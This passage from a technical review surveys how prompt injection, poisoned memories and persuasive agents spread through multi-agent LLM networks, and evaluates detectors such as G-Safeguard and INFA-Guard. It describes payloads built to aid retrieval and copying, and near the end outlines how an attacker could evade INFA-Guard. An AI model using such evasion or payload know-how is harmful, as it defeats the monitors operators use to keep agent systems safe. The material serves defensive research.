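The six-agent system shows both effects. B reads only A, and F reads nobody. Suppose a developer adds an arrow either from F to B or from B to F. The table gives the number of agents infected besides the attacker under two models from the previous section. The cascade figures are averages, with probability 0.5 per arrow. Under the majority rule, an agent becomes compromised when more than half of the agents it reads are compromised.

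| Added arrow | Cascade, attacker at A | Cascade, attacker at F | Majority rule, attacker at A | Majority rule, attacker at F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.66 | 0.88 | 1 | 0 |
| F→B | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0 | 0 |
| B→F | 1.99 | 0.88 | 5 | 0 |

An extra arrow can never help in the cascade, because clean sources give no protection there. Under the majority rule, adding the arrow from F to B protects B from an attacker at A, because half of what B reads is then clean.

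If the link runs from B to F instead, F reads only B, so once B is compromised, F is too. C then loses the clean source that had protected it and is compromised, followed by D and E. A link from a sheltered agent to an exposed one can therefore protect the system, but reversing it lets the attacker reach the agent that was supplying corrections.

Hubs matter for the same reason. In a plain two-way star of five agents under the majority rule, an attacker at the hub converts all four others, because they read only the hub. An attacker at an outer agent converts nobody, because the hub also reads three clean agents. A single attacker in a complete graph of five agents also converts nobody. In the cascade, however, the complete graph is the most exposed layout, since it contains every route the others have.

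This helps to explain the *NetSafe* results. In its star network, all five honest agents read the attacker, which was one of each agent's three sources (assuming the star includes an outer ring). In the complete graph, all five also read the attacker, but it was only one of five sources. A second attacker raised that to two of five, which may be why it did so much damage. In both the cycle and the tree, only two agents read the attacker directly. The tree still did worse, possibly because agents at the bottom of a tree read just one other agent and get no other view once that agent is compromised.

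Language models follow neither rule exactly. Under the majority rule, one attacker in a complete graph of six agents would have changed no answers, but in *NetSafe* it lowered the honest agents' scores by 13 points.

The correcting effect can reach the attacker too. When Yu and colleagues had the attacker defend stereotypes, the honest agents almost never gave in, and the attacker began to give more right answers. Its accuracy rose from 4.7 to 22.8 percent in the complete graph, where it read messages from five honest agents, but never got above 10.9 percent in the tree, where it read messages from two. So more links may help or hurt depending on whether the honest agents recognise the content as wrong. They recognised stereotypes easily but found well-argued falsehoods about physics or history harder to reject.

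### Payloads that fade

The honest-town experiment is equally early and used a small model, Llama 3 8B. Men and colleagues simulated towns of 20 agents for 150 rounds, with one attacker that could talk only to its direct neighbours. Agents talked in pairs, and each had its own memory. One agent asked a question, and the other answered from the most relevant item in its memory. The first agent then stored the answer.

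The attacker's memory contained false information, such as a wrong answer about which restaurant was best. In some runs, the false item came with a string of text that made agents more likely to retrieve it. In others, it also had text that made them copy it. Men and colleagues tested all agents with multiple-choice questions and counted how often they picked the attacker's answer. The percentages below are the highest reached during a run, averaged over towns where few, half or nearly all of the agents started with the right information:

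| Payload | Complete graph | Line | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 16.8 | 13.3 | 14.4 |
| Text that aids retrieval | 69.5 | 20.7 | 20.0 |
| Text that aids retrieval and copying | 90.5 | 44.2 | 38.9 |

To find out why the second payload did so poorly in the line and the star, Men and colleagues passed it through a series of answers. Each agent reworded what it had retrieved, and the added string gradually disappeared. By the third pass, the payload was no easier to retrieve than an irrelevant item. Its ability to mislead agents that did retrieve it lasted somewhat longer.

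Fading matters less in a complete graph because the attacker can send the original message to every agent, whereas in a line most agents can only get a version that several others have reworded. Infection levelled off after about 40 rounds in the line and the star, but was still rising in the complete graph when the experiment ended.

The low figure for the star suggests that the attacker was at an outer agent, since a hub could have sent the original to every other agent. If so, this result doesn't conflict with *NetSafe*, which put the attacker at the centre.

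The text that aids copying roughly doubled the attack's success in the line and the star. Some of the protection in those layouts therefore came from a weakness in the payload. A developer who chose a line based on the second row of the table would get less protection than expected against the attack in the third row.

The number of agents had a similar effect. In complete graphs, the payload without the copying text succeeded in 97 percent of answers with 6 agents, 69 percent with 20 and 32 percent with 100. The attacker can have only a limited number of conversations in 150 rounds, so in a large town it depends on other agents to pass the payload on. With the copying text, the attack still succeeded in 85 percent of answers with 100 agents.

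### One persuader or two

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (August 2026) used larger and less regular networks. Its five graphs, of 18 to 42 agents each, came from real Twitter follower networks. Each run lasted ten rounds, and the models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most-followed agent had instructions to argue for a policy, such as a carbon tax. In half of the 4,400 runs, a second persuader, placed fairly far from the first, argued against it.

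After every round, the experimenters asked each of the other agents how much it agreed with the policy. They calculated a score from 0 to 1 using the probabilities that the model gave to seven possible answers. An agent counted as moving towards the first persuader if its score rose by at least 0.10 over the run.

One graph was much denser than the rest, with 65 percent of possible links, compared with 10 to 26 percent. With one persuader, 22 to 52 percent of agents in the dense graph moved towards it, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 83 percent in the sparser graphs. With two persuaders, the order reversed, and 49 to 68 percent of agents in the dense graph moved towards the first persuader, compared with 37 to 55 percent in the sparser graphs.

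The agents' starting opinions are a simpler explanation than density for why the dense graph seemed to slow a lone persuader and help one with a rival. The experimenters set each agent's starting opinion according to its position relative to the persuaders. In the dense graph with one persuader, nearly all agents started out agreeing with the persuader, so they had less room to move. With two persuaders, starting opinions were centred on neutral. The paper acknowledges that position and starting opinion are linked and leaves a test with random starting opinions to future work. The experiments also used only one dense graph, so the comparison can't separate the effect of density from that of anything else unusual about that graph.

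With one persuader, agents' average opinions generally moved towards the persuader and away from the model's default opinion, which is the one it gives when asked without any context. When a second persuader argued the opposite side, average opinions ended up much closer to that default. An opposing persuader would therefore help against a false claim that the model rejects by default, but might do little when the model has no firm default.

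The paper also compares messages that came directly from a persuader with messages that other agents had passed on. With two persuaders, direct messages shifted opinions in the expected direction on all four models. Relayed messages usually had a much smaller effect, though on Gemini 2.5 Pro those from the second persuader had about as much effect as direct ones. For most models, a central position seems to help a persuader mainly by giving it many direct readers. The experimenters always made the most-followed agent the first persuader, so they didn't test how much less influence it would have had in another position.

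### Reaching one particular agent

Some attackers need to reach only the one agent that can delete files or run commands. Liang and colleagues studied attacks of this kind, which start at an agent that reads outside material and must pass through others to reach the one with those powers.

Their contamination model gives each agent a level between 0 (clean) and 1 (fully contaminated). To update an agent in each round, the model averages the levels of the agents it reads from and raises that average to a power greater than 1, which reduces weak contamination proportionally more than strong. The result is the share of the agent's remaining clean part that becomes contaminated. With an exponent of 1.4, a clean agent that reads one fully contaminated agent and one clean one rises to 0.38 in a single round, but only to 0.14 if it reads one fully contaminated agent and three clean ones. Clean sources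 therefore dilute contamination, whereas they make no difference in the update rule of Xie and colleagues. In tests on five layouts, the model predicted well which agents would be more contaminated than others, but it somewhat overestimated the levels.

Liang and colleagues tested three frameworks with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Averaged across frameworks and models, the attack got the target agent to act in 64 percent of runs in the star layout, 61 percent in the tree, 57 percent in the ring, 54 percent in the chain and 51 percent in the mesh. The model again mattered at least as much as the layout. The attack succeeded in an average of 50 percent of runs with GPT-4o and 66 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

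In every layout, attacks that used knowledge of the graph succeeded far more often than attacks that ignored it and spread the content as widely as possible. Using the contamination model to choose a route helped further only in the star and the mesh, where several routes led to the target. Developers can't rely on keeping the layout secret, because Liang and colleagues worked out most of it from outside the system.

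They also argue that networks filter harmful content, because agents check, reword or drop what they receive. A chain has many such steps, and a mesh has many agents whose messages can dilute or contradict the payload. In a star or tree, a hub can pass the payload on with less loss. As evidence, they found that two existing attacks, which had worked on single agents in up to 77 percent of cases, never worked on a multi-agent system. This comparison probably exaggerates the filtering, because an attack on a single agent counted as a success if it got a click on a malicious pop-up or a wrong output, while an attack on a multi-agent system had to make it carry out a harmful action such as deleting a file.

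A more recent comparison, *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), suggests that no ranking of layouts holds for all models. It tested a lead agent and four specialists on harmful tasks. With Qwen3-VL, the star had by far the highest rate of harm, at 37 percent, compared with 20 to 21 percent for the chain and the mesh. With Llama 70B, the mesh was highest at 36 percent, though the other arrangements ranged from 26 to 35 percent. With GPT-5.4, the rate was never above 3 percent, so the layout could make little difference.

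### Reliable and below the threshold

Developers add links between agents because agents that compare answers make fewer mistakes. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, derive mathematically when a network can have enough links to be reliable but few enough to stay below the threshold at which compromise spreads. Their result depends on some strong assumptions.

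The first half of the calculation deals with reliability when nobody is spreading errors. Each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and one from each neighbour, breaking ties at random. The answers are independent and equally likely to be right. If each is right 80 percent of the time, an agent with two neighbours is right 89.6 percent of the time, and one with four neighbours is right 94.2 percent of the time. Going from two neighbours to three doesn't improve accuracy, because it only makes ties possible. To reach a target of 90 percent, every agent therefore needs at least four neighbours. Niu and colleagues call this minimum k*.

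The second half uses a version of the threshold from the previous section. Suppose an infected agent exposes each neighbour to a false claim τ times on average before someone corrects it, and each exposure converts a clean agent with probability q. All links run both ways. The expected number of new infections per infected agent is then

R = qτρ(M)

where ρ(M) is the spectral radius, as before. Early spread dies out if R is below 1.

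The two halves combine through a fact about two-way graphs, which is that the spectral radius is never smaller than the average number of neighbours. That average can't be below k* if every agent has at least k* neighbours, so every reliable network satisfies

R ≥ qτk*

If qτk* is 1 or more, no reliable network is below the threshold. If it is less than 1, a connected network in which every agent has exactly k* neighbours meets both requirements and has the lowest possible R, provided such a network exists. None exists, for example, when k* is 3 and the number of agents is odd.

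With six agents, τ at 0.6 and q at one third, each link contributes 0.2:

| Layout | Neighbours per agent | Accuracy of the vote | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 89.6% | 0.4 |
| Everyone linked to all but one other | 4 | 94.2% | 0.8 |
| Complete graph | 5 | 94.2% | 1.0 |

The ring just misses the 90 percent target, and the complete graph is exactly at the threshold. The layout in between meets both requirements. If q rises to one half, the middle layout's R becomes 1.2, and no layout meets both. Niu and colleagues give an example with 32 agents that are each right only 65 percent of the time, so each needs 16 neighbours to reach 90 percent. With τ at 0.12, this is feasible if q is one third but impossible if q is two thirds.

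The result also assumes that adding a link doesn't weaken the existing ones. If each infected agent instead divides a fixed amount of exposure b among its readers, R equals qb in every network where each agent has at least one reader, so extra links don't affect the threshold. A framework that puts an agent's full output into every reader's context is closer to the first case, and agents that talk to one partner at a time are closer to the second.

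Two networks on the same side of the threshold can still differ in how safe they are. Niu and colleagues simulated 32 agents with a fixed budget and an R of 1.2 in every network. At least seven agents became infected in 16 to 28 percent of runs, depending on the number of neighbours. When each link instead had a fixed exposure and q was one third, that share rose from 5 percent with 16 neighbours to 20 percent with 30.

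In practice, agents' answers are rarely independent, especially if the agents run on the same model and make the same mistakes. Extra neighbours then improve accuracy less than the formula predicts, and the network may not reach the reliability target however many are added.

A more basic problem is that the two halves describe different kinds of agents. Agents in the first half take a majority vote, while a single false message can convert an agent in the second half no matter how many correct ones it receives. If agents took a majority vote in both halves, a lone attacker would struggle to convert a well-connected agent, and extra links could offer protection, as the arrow from F to B did. So reliability and safety conflict only to the extent that one persuasive message can override several correct ones.

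Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment with six agents based on Grok 4.3, but it doesn't settle this point. They planted a false claim with one agent in each of 36 fictional tasks and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it. On average, 0.67 neighbours did so in the ring, 1.33 when each agent had four neighbours, and 1.67 in the complete graph, which is one third of the exposed neighbours in every case.

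In the 12 tasks that ran to the end, the false claim reached 20 percent of the other agents in the ring and 33 percent in both denser layouts. The 33 percent limit followed from the design. The experimenters gave each agent a reliability score for its own information and another for the false report, and the model went by the higher score in all 420 decisions. The false report outscored the private information of two agents in six, so in the denser layouts the claim had converted everyone it could. Agents also saw reports only from neighbours that had adopted the claim, so extra links could not have a correcting effect in this experiment.

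In a 2025 experiment cited by Niu and colleagues, Shen and colleagues planted correct and incorrect outputs in systems with different layouts and measured how each changed the final decision. Moderately sparse graphs could suppress the errors while keeping the useful information. This supports the idea that a middle range of density works best, but where that range lies presumably depends on how easily a single wrong message sways a particular model.

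## Detectors that separate attackers from infected agents

Developers choose a layout before a system starts, when they can't know where an attack will begin, but a detector works while the agents are running. After each round, it processes the agents' messages, estimates which agents are compromised, and cuts them off or repairs them before the next round.

### Scoring agents from their messages

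Many detectors follow a design that Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *G-Safeguard* (2025). It converts text into embeddings, lists of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each agent has an embedding of what it has written so far, and each arrow has an embedding of the messages sent along it.

A graph neural network then updates each agent's numbers using the numbers for the agents it reads and for the arrows between them. In the six-agent system, D's numbers include some information about B, C and E after one update, and about A and F after another. A classifier uses the final numbers to estimate the probability that each agent is an attacker. Two agents that write the same wrong answer can therefore get different probabilities, depending on what they read.

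To train the network, Wang and colleagues simulated conversations in which they told some agents to spread misinformation, so they knew the right label for every agent. When G-Safeguard labels an agent as an attacker in a live system, it removes the agent's outgoing arrows. If it labels B as an attacker, for example, D stops reading B's messages.

With GPT-4o-mini in random layouts, the share of agents giving malicious or incorrect answers to common-sense questions started at 28.8 percent. After three rounds, it was 54.2 percent without a defence and 29.4 percent with G-Safeguard. G-Safeguard therefore stopped nearly all of the spread, and most of the remaining wrong answers were probably ordinary mistakes. A version trained on eight agents also worked on larger systems without retraining. With 65 agents, it cut the share from 50.8 to 11.5 percent.

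In a few tests with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, attacks succeeded more often with G-Safeguard than without it, by up to 3.5 points. The increase was clearest when agents based on Claude 3.5 Haiku were attacked through their tools. Their attack success rate rose in all four layouts, for example from 16.7 to 25.0 percent in the star. The detector was trained on conversations from GPT-4o-mini, so it may have misjudged Claude's replies and cut off honest agents whose messages were helping the others.

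### Training without examples of attacks

Operators rarely have labelled recordings of attacks, and the next attack may look different. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a detector only on conversations without attacks. It created artificial anomalies by adding random noise to the embeddings of some normal replies. The detector learned to represent normal agents with similar vectors and the altered agents with different ones. In use, it gives an agent a high anomaly score if the agent's vector differs, on average, from those of the other agents.

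They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacker scores higher than a randomly chosen honest agent. Guessing gives 50 percent. With GPT-4o-mini, BlindGuard's AUC ranged from 60 to 94 percent depending on the attack and layout, and G-Safeguard's ranged from 94 to 100 percent. But when they trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and tested it on poisoned memories, its AUC was only 60 to 64 percent, while BlindGuard's was 73 to 79 percent. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a later detector that also needs no labelled attacks. Its AUC was above 90 percent in every setting, though G-Safeguard still gave the best protection overall.

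The BlindGuard results assume that the operator knows how many attackers there are. Every test had exactly three, and the detector always flagged the three agents with the highest scores. In a system without attackers, the same rule would cut off three honest agents.

Scoring agents by how much they differ from the rest also works only if most of them are clean. Suppose A has infected B, C, D and E, and all five now write much the same thing. F, the only clean agent, gets the highest anomaly score. Miao and colleagues intend BlindGuard to run right after the agents' first answers, when an infection is unlikely to have spread that far.

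### Infection without the attackers

G-Safeguard and BlindGuard give each agent a single score, which doesn't separate attackers from the agents they have infected. To test how much this matters, Zhou and colleagues let attackers act for only one round, then had the defence deal with either the attackers alone or both the attackers and the infected agents. When infected agents remained, the attack success rate after three rounds was 11 percent higher for memory attacks and 30 percent higher for tool attacks.

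A single score can also point to the wrong agents. Yan and colleagues describe a memory attack in which the three agents that their risk scorer rated most suspicious were all honest agents that the attackers had influenced. Cutting off those three would have left every attacker in place. (Their system found the attackers by going on to examine the messages and memories around the suspects.)

Isolating agents has drawbacks even when the detector labels them correctly. *SAIGuard* (2026) criticises defences that detect and then isolate agents, because the damage may be done before detection and the system loses the work the isolated agents were doing. An infected agent may have a useful role and need only a corrected reply.

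### Two scores and a penalty

INFA-Guard also uses a graph of embeddings, but it tracks how they change. For each agent, it uses the embedding of the latest reply, the change since the previous reply, and the average over all rounds. It does the same for messages. If an attacker argues for one wrong answer throughout, its embedding should change little, while an infected agent's embedding should shift when it abandons its original answer. The network has separate branches for earlier and later rounds because an infection looks different at different stages.

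The network gives each agent i two probabilities, Pₐ(i) that it is an attacker and Pᵢₙ(i) that it is infected. Training adjusts the network to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = L_atk + L_inf + γL_topo

L_atk and L_inf are standard cross-entropy losses, which are large when the probabilities disagree with the labels. L_topo penalises the network for calling an agent infected when none of its neighbours looks suspicious. For one agent in one round, it is

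Pᵢₙ(i) × (1 − max Pₐ(j))² × (1 − max Pᵢₙ(j))²

where each maximum is taken over i's neighbours j. L_topo is the average over all agents and rounds, and its weight γ is 0.1.

For example, E reads only D. Suppose E has an infection probability of 0.8, and D has an attack probability of 0.1 and an infection probability of 0.2. The penalty for E is

0.8 × 0.9² × 0.8² ≈ 0.415

If D's infection probability were 0.9 instead, the penalty would fall to 0.8 × 0.9² × 0.1² ≈ 0.006. The network can therefore reduce the penalty by lowering E's score or raising D's.

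The penalty is based on Property A.1, by which every infected agent has a compromised in-neighbour, but it has only a weak effect on the network. Suppose the training label for E is "infected" even though D is clean, perhaps because D made an honest mistake and E adopted it. The label then pushes E's probability up from 0.8 while the penalty pushes it down. The label's push is about 24 times as strong, based on the slopes of the two terms (1/0.8 = 1.25, against 0.1 × 0.9² × 0.8² ≈ 0.052). The network can still learn such exceptions if the training data contain enough of them.

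### Correcting isolated predictions

The trace-back rule has more force after the network has made its predictions, when a set of fixed rules can overrule them. If an agent is flagged as infected and has a flagged neighbour, it keeps its label. If none of its neighbours is flagged, INFA-Guard does one of two things:

- It relabels the agent as clean if the agent's infection score isn't rising and the nearest flagged attacker is more than two hops away or can't reach it at all.
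- Otherwise, it keeps the agent's label and flags a neighbour as well. It takes the highest attack score and the highest infection score among the neighbours. If the attack score is higher, the neighbour that has it becomes an attacker. If not, the neighbour with the highest infection score becomes infected.

To catch infections early, INFA-Guard also flags a neighbour in this way when an agent it considers clean has a rising infection score.

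INFA-Guard smooths a score by adding 30 percent of the new score to 70 percent of the previous smoothed score. It counts the score as rising if the smoothed score goes up by at least 0.05, which requires the new score to be at least 0.17 above the previous smoothed score.

In the example with D and E, suppose E's smoothed score was 0.2 before its new score of 0.8. The smoothed score rises to 0.38, so E keeps its label and INFA-Guard looks for the agent responsible. D is the only candidate. Its infection score of 0.2 is higher than its attack score of 0.1, so INFA-Guard labels it infected, even though that score is low.

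### Replacing agents and rewriting replies

INFA-Guard leaves the graph's arrows in place and replaces each agent it has labelled an attacker with a copy of the apparently clean agent that has the lowest attack score. The copy includes that agent's language model, role, memory and tools. INFA-Guard also has a language model rewrite each infected agent's reply, so that the agents downstream receive a corrected version.

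Copying an agent makes sense in a debate, where all agents have the same job, but it would be more disruptive in the six-agent system. If INFA-Guard replaced B with a copy of E, the system would have two reviewers and no agent to summarise A's findings. The copied agent might also carry a payload that the detector missed, and the repair would then spread that payload to another position.

The rewriting instructions tell the language model to remove harmful content and also to give the correct answer, taking the other agents' replies into account. The experiments used GPT-4o for this rewriting, even when the agents ran on the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Some of the improvement in those runs may therefore come from a better model answering the questions. Having GPT-4o rewrite the replies of randomly chosen agents would show how much.

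### Results over three rounds

Zhou and colleagues tested INFA-Guard on agents running GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B-A22B. In the prompt-injection tests, attackers argued for wrong answers to common-sense questions (CSQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and school mathematics questions (GSM8K). Other tests used malicious tools or poisoned memories. As before, the attack success rate is the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly. These are the percentages after three rounds in random layouts:

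| Model and test | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, CSQA | 59.3 | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MMLU | 41.0 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | 18.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool attacks | 67.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, memory attacks | 38.3 | 18.0 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3, CSQA | 79.3 | 26.3 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3, MMLU | 58.3 | 22.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3, GSM8K | 11.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
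| Qwen3, tool attacks | 14.3 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3, memory attacks | 44.0 | 13.3 | 8.7 |

The average reduction compared with no defence was 33 percentage points. The system's overall decisions improved too. With GPT-4o-mini, the majority answer to common-sense questions was right 76.7 percent of the time with INFA-Guard and 41.7 percent without it.

INFA-Guard tied with G-Safeguard on school mathematics, probably because there was little to improve. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, 6.7 percent of agents were wrong after the first round, and both detectors kept the figure there.

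Zhou and colleagues report that AgentSafe, a defence that restricts what information agents may pass on, reduced the success rate of tool attacks against Qwen3 to 0.3 percent, compared with 3.7 percent for INFA-Guard. This contradicts their claim that INFA-Guard had the lowest attack success rate in every scenario. AgentSafe did poorly elsewhere, though, leaving the rate at 75.8 percent on common-sense questions with the same model.

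INFA-Guard also worked on larger systems without retraining, although attacks on these systems succeeded less often even without a defence. With 20 agents, the attack success rate after three rounds was 20.9 percent without a defence and 9.1 percent with INFA-Guard. With 50 agents, the rates were 17.3 and 9.2 percent. Zhou and colleagues describe the 50-agent system as "self-healing" because its rate with INFA-Guard fell from 10.2 percent after the first round to 9.2 percent after the third, but such a small drop could easily be due to chance.

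Removing any one of the main components, including the features that track change, the separate infection score, the penalty and the correction rules, made the results worse. Removing the repair step hurt most, leaving an attack success rate of 12.9 percent. INFA-Guard's treatment of flagged agents therefore seems to matter more than any single part of its detection method. This makes it more important to know how much of the benefit comes from GPT-4o's answers.

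INFA-Guard required modest extra computation. The language model it uses for repairs processed 7.2 percent as much input text as the agents and wrote 9.3 percent as much output. Inspector, a defence that adds an agent to check messages, processed more than twice as much input as the agents.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge two limits of INFA-Guard. It learns from simulated attacks with known labels, which may be hard to produce in some fields. It also has to observe at least one round of conversation, so it can't prevent harm done in that round.

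### When an infection arrives through a file

The correction rules assume that the graph shows every route by which an agent could have been infected. Suppose the attacker at F writes a note in a shared file, and B reads it. The file isn't in the graph, where B's only in-neighbour is A, which is clean, and no route leads from F to B.

The outcome depends on how quickly B's infection score rises. If its smoothed score was 0.5 and the new score is 0.6, the smoothed score rises by only 0.03, so INFA-Guard relabels B as clean, and B can go on to infect D.

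If the smoothed score was 0.2 and the new score is 0.9, the smoothed score rises by 0.21. INFA-Guard keeps B's label but also flags A, because A is B's only neighbour. If A's attack score is higher than its infection score, even if they are only 0.10 and 0.05, INFA-Guard replaces A with a copy of another agent. The system then loses an honest agent, and the attacker at F may still be there.

The rules can also clear B after a delay. If B's score stays at 0.9, its smoothed score rises by less each round as it approaches 0.9. In the sixth consecutive round at 0.9, the rise is only 0.035. If A isn't flagged in that round, INFA-Guard labels B clean even though the network's estimated probability of infection is still 90 percent. The published tests lasted three rounds, too short for this to happen.

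Those tests also give little indication of the trace-back rule's drawbacks. In the simulations, attackers influenced other agents through messages, and the graph included every link that carried them. The graphs could also be so dense that the rule hardly mattered. In one example from Yan and colleagues, taken from tests modelled on those of INFA-Guard, three of the eight agents are attackers, and every honest agent reads the same attacker. Once a detector has flagged that attacker, no infected agent can appear isolated, so the correction rules for isolated agents never apply. Testing the rule would require a sparse graph and some infections that arrive by an unrecorded route.

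### Later tests

Yan and colleagues ran INFA-Guard again to compare it with their own system, PropGuard. They followed the original procedure for building the systems and attacks, but got weaker results. Both sets of figures below are attack success rates for GPT-4o-mini in random layouts:

| Test | Zhou and colleagues: no defence | With INFA-Guard | Yan and colleagues: no defence | With INFA-Guard |
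|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 59.3 | 23.3 | 44.7 | 28.7 |
| MMLU | 41.0 | 15.0 | 44.3 | 17.7 |
| Tool attacks | 67.5 | 2.1 | 48.3 | 17.7 |
| Memory attacks | 38.3 | 6.1 | 45.7 | 12.3 |

INFA-Guard still cut the rate substantially in all four tests, but its advantage over G-Safeguard was less consistent. G-Safeguard did slightly better on common-sense questions, with a rate of 27.3 percent. On MATH, a different set of mathematics questions, INFA-Guard made almost no difference in the chain, and in the tree the rate was higher with it (26.7 percent) than without it (23.3 percent). Yan and colleagues were promoting a competing system, PropGuard, which came out ahead in most of their comparisons, so a test by a team without its own detector would be more convincing.

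In *MAPLE-Guard*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an adapted version of INFA-Guard against poisoned memories that agents save and later share. Yijin Zhou is also the lead author of the INFA-Guard paper. The team measured how often an honest agent's final answer both drew on poisoned memory and failed the task. On three tests with agents based on Qwen3.5-122B, the adapted version reduced this rate from 51.4 to 8.2 percent, from 38.2 to 2.3 percent and from 34.7 to 24.9 percent.

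INFA-Guard had almost no effect on the same tests with gemma-4-31B. The shares were 75.1, 67.8 and 68.8 percent without a defence, and 78.2, 66.7 and 68.9 percent with it. MAPLE-Guard, which checks memories when agents save, retrieve or share them, brought all three below 6 percent. However, it received feedback on whether earlier answers had been correct, which an operator often can't supply. Xiong and colleagues caution that the results depend on how they adapted each defence, so the failure on gemma may not apply to the original INFA-Guard.

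*Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) adapted two older detectors, G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, to a different kind of system, a recommender in which some agents represent users and others represent items. In one set of tests, the detectors gave the item agents little protection except in the densest network.

In the published tests of INFA-Guard, the attackers did not try to evade it. An attacker that knew how it worked might answer correctly at first and switch later, so that its embeddings changed like those of an infected agent. INFA-Guard might then rewrite the attacker's replies but leave it in place, where it could try again every round. An attacker could also exploit the correction rules by infecting B through a file, so that INFA-Guard replaces A.

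## Finding the origin after the fact

A detector can limit an attack without establishing where it began. An investigator who examines the system afterwards knows at best which agents are compromised, and must work out which one the attacker reached first. The repaired trace-back theorem implies that an attacker lies upstream of every infected agent, but in a system with cycles nearly every agent may be upstream.

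### Intersecting the lists of candidates

Suppose there was one attacker agent and the graph shows every route between agents. Each compromised agent then has a list of possible origins, made up of itself and everything upstream of it. The attacker must be on all of the lists, so the investigator keeps only the agents that the lists have in common. In the six-agent system with arrows A→B, A→C, F→C, B→D, C→D, D→E and E→D, this gives:

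| Compromised agents found | Possible origins |
|---|---|
| E | all six |
| D and E | all six |
| C, D and E | A, C, F |
| B and C | A |
| B and F | none |

Finding that D is compromised as well as E doesn't narrow the search, because every other agent can reach both. Compromised agents near the top of the graph narrow it much more. If B and C are both compromised, A is the only possible origin, since no other agent can reach both. The lists for B and F have no agent in common, so if both are compromised, there were at least two attackers or the graph is missing a route.

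Message times can shorten the list of possible origins. In the order used earlier (B→D, A→B, F→C, C→D, A→C, D→E, E→D), A couldn't have infected D or E. If C, D and E are compromised, only C and F remain as possible origins.

Without times, the investigator can still ask which candidate best explains the pattern. Suppose C, D and E are compromised, B is clean, and nobody can check A and F because an operator restarted them, which wiped their contexts. If each arrow gets one chance to transmit, with probability 0.5, the pattern has a probability of 1/4 if C was the attacker, because C→D and D→E both had to work. It is 1/8 if the attacker was F, and 1/16 if it was A, because A→B also had to fail. If the three were equally likely beforehand, the probability of being the attacker is now 57 percent for C, 29 percent for F and 14 percent for A.

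But A and F read outside material and C doesn't. If we assume beforehand that A and F are each ten times as likely as C to be the entry point, F becomes the most likely origin at 59 percent and C drops to 12 percent. The estimate depends at least as much on where attackers usually get in as on the graph.

### Counting the orders of infection

When links run both ways, any infected agent in a connected group could have infected all the others, so intersecting lists doesn't narrow down the candidates. Shah and Zaman (2009), in *Rumors in a Network*, showed how to rank them. In their model, a rumour starts at one node, and every node that receives it keeps it. An infected node passes the rumour to each neighbour after a random delay, with delays distributed so that every clean neighbour of the infected group is always equally likely to be next. The investigator knows which nodes are infected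 but not when each was infected, and has no prior reason to suspect one node more than another.

The rumour must have reached the nodes in some order, with each node after the source coming later than a neighbour that infected it. Shah and Zaman count how many such orders are possible from each candidate. In a regular tree, which has no cycles and gives every node the same number of neighbours, all the possible orders are equally likely. The likeliest source is therefore the node with the most orders. They call this count the node's rumour centrality:

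R(v) = n! / (T₁ × T₂ × … × Tₙ)

Here n is the number of infected nodes. With v at the top of the infected tree, each node's T is the number of nodes in the branch that starts at it, counting itself. The formula works because the nodes can be ordered in n! ways, and each node must come first within its own branch, which happens in one ordering out of T.

For example, suppose five neighbouring agents are infected in a long line with two-way links, and the agents beyond them on both sides are clean:

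| Candidate | Branch sizes | Orders | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 120/120 = 1 | 1/16 |
| Second | 5, 1, 3, 2, 1 | 120/30 = 4 | 4/16 |
| Third | 5, 2, 1, 2, 1 | 120/20 = 6 | 6/16 |
| Fourth | 5, 1, 3, 2, 1 | 120/30 = 4 | 4/16 |
| Fifth | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 120/120 = 1 | 1/16 |

An infection that started at the first agent could only move right, so it could spread in just one order. One that started at the middle agent had to take two steps left and two steps right, which it could do in six orders. The middle agent is the best guess for the source, but it is wrong in 10 of 16 cases. The source is the middle agent or one of its neighbours in 14 of the 16.

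The clean agents at either end are essential because, if the five agents were the whole system, an infection starting at any of them would end up infecting all five, and counting orders would not help identify the origin. Small agent systems can easily become fully infected, as the five-agent star did in Xie and colleagues' codeword experiment.

### How often the best guess is right

When agents are connected in a line, guessing that the middle infected agent is the source becomes less reliable as the infection grows. Each new infection extends the group to the left or right at random, so the middle tends to move away from the source. With 101 infected agents, the middle one is the source only about 8 percent of the time, and Shah and Zaman prove that this probability tends to zero as the number of infected agents grows.

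On a regular tree where every node has three neighbours, the chance that the best guess is the source tends to 1/4 as the infection spreads. A node is the best guess when no branch from it contains more than half of the infected nodes. A branch of the source that gets ahead early has more clean neighbours and so grows faster. In the long run, every division of the infected nodes among the source's three branches is equally likely, and each branch has a 1/4 chance of containing more than half of them. Only one branch can have more than half, so the chance that one does is 3/4, and the guess is right in the remaining 1/4 of cases.

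Shah and Zaman show that for any larger number of neighbours, the probability stays above zero and never exceeds 1/2 in the long run. Dong, Zhang and Tan (2013), in *Rooting out the Rumor Culprit from Suspects*, credit the same pair with a later result that puts the probability between 0.25 and 0.307, however many neighbours each node has. Small misses are more common than large ones. *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees* (2011) shows that on random networks where every node has the same number of neighbours, the chance of missing the source by more than k hops falls exponentially as k grows.

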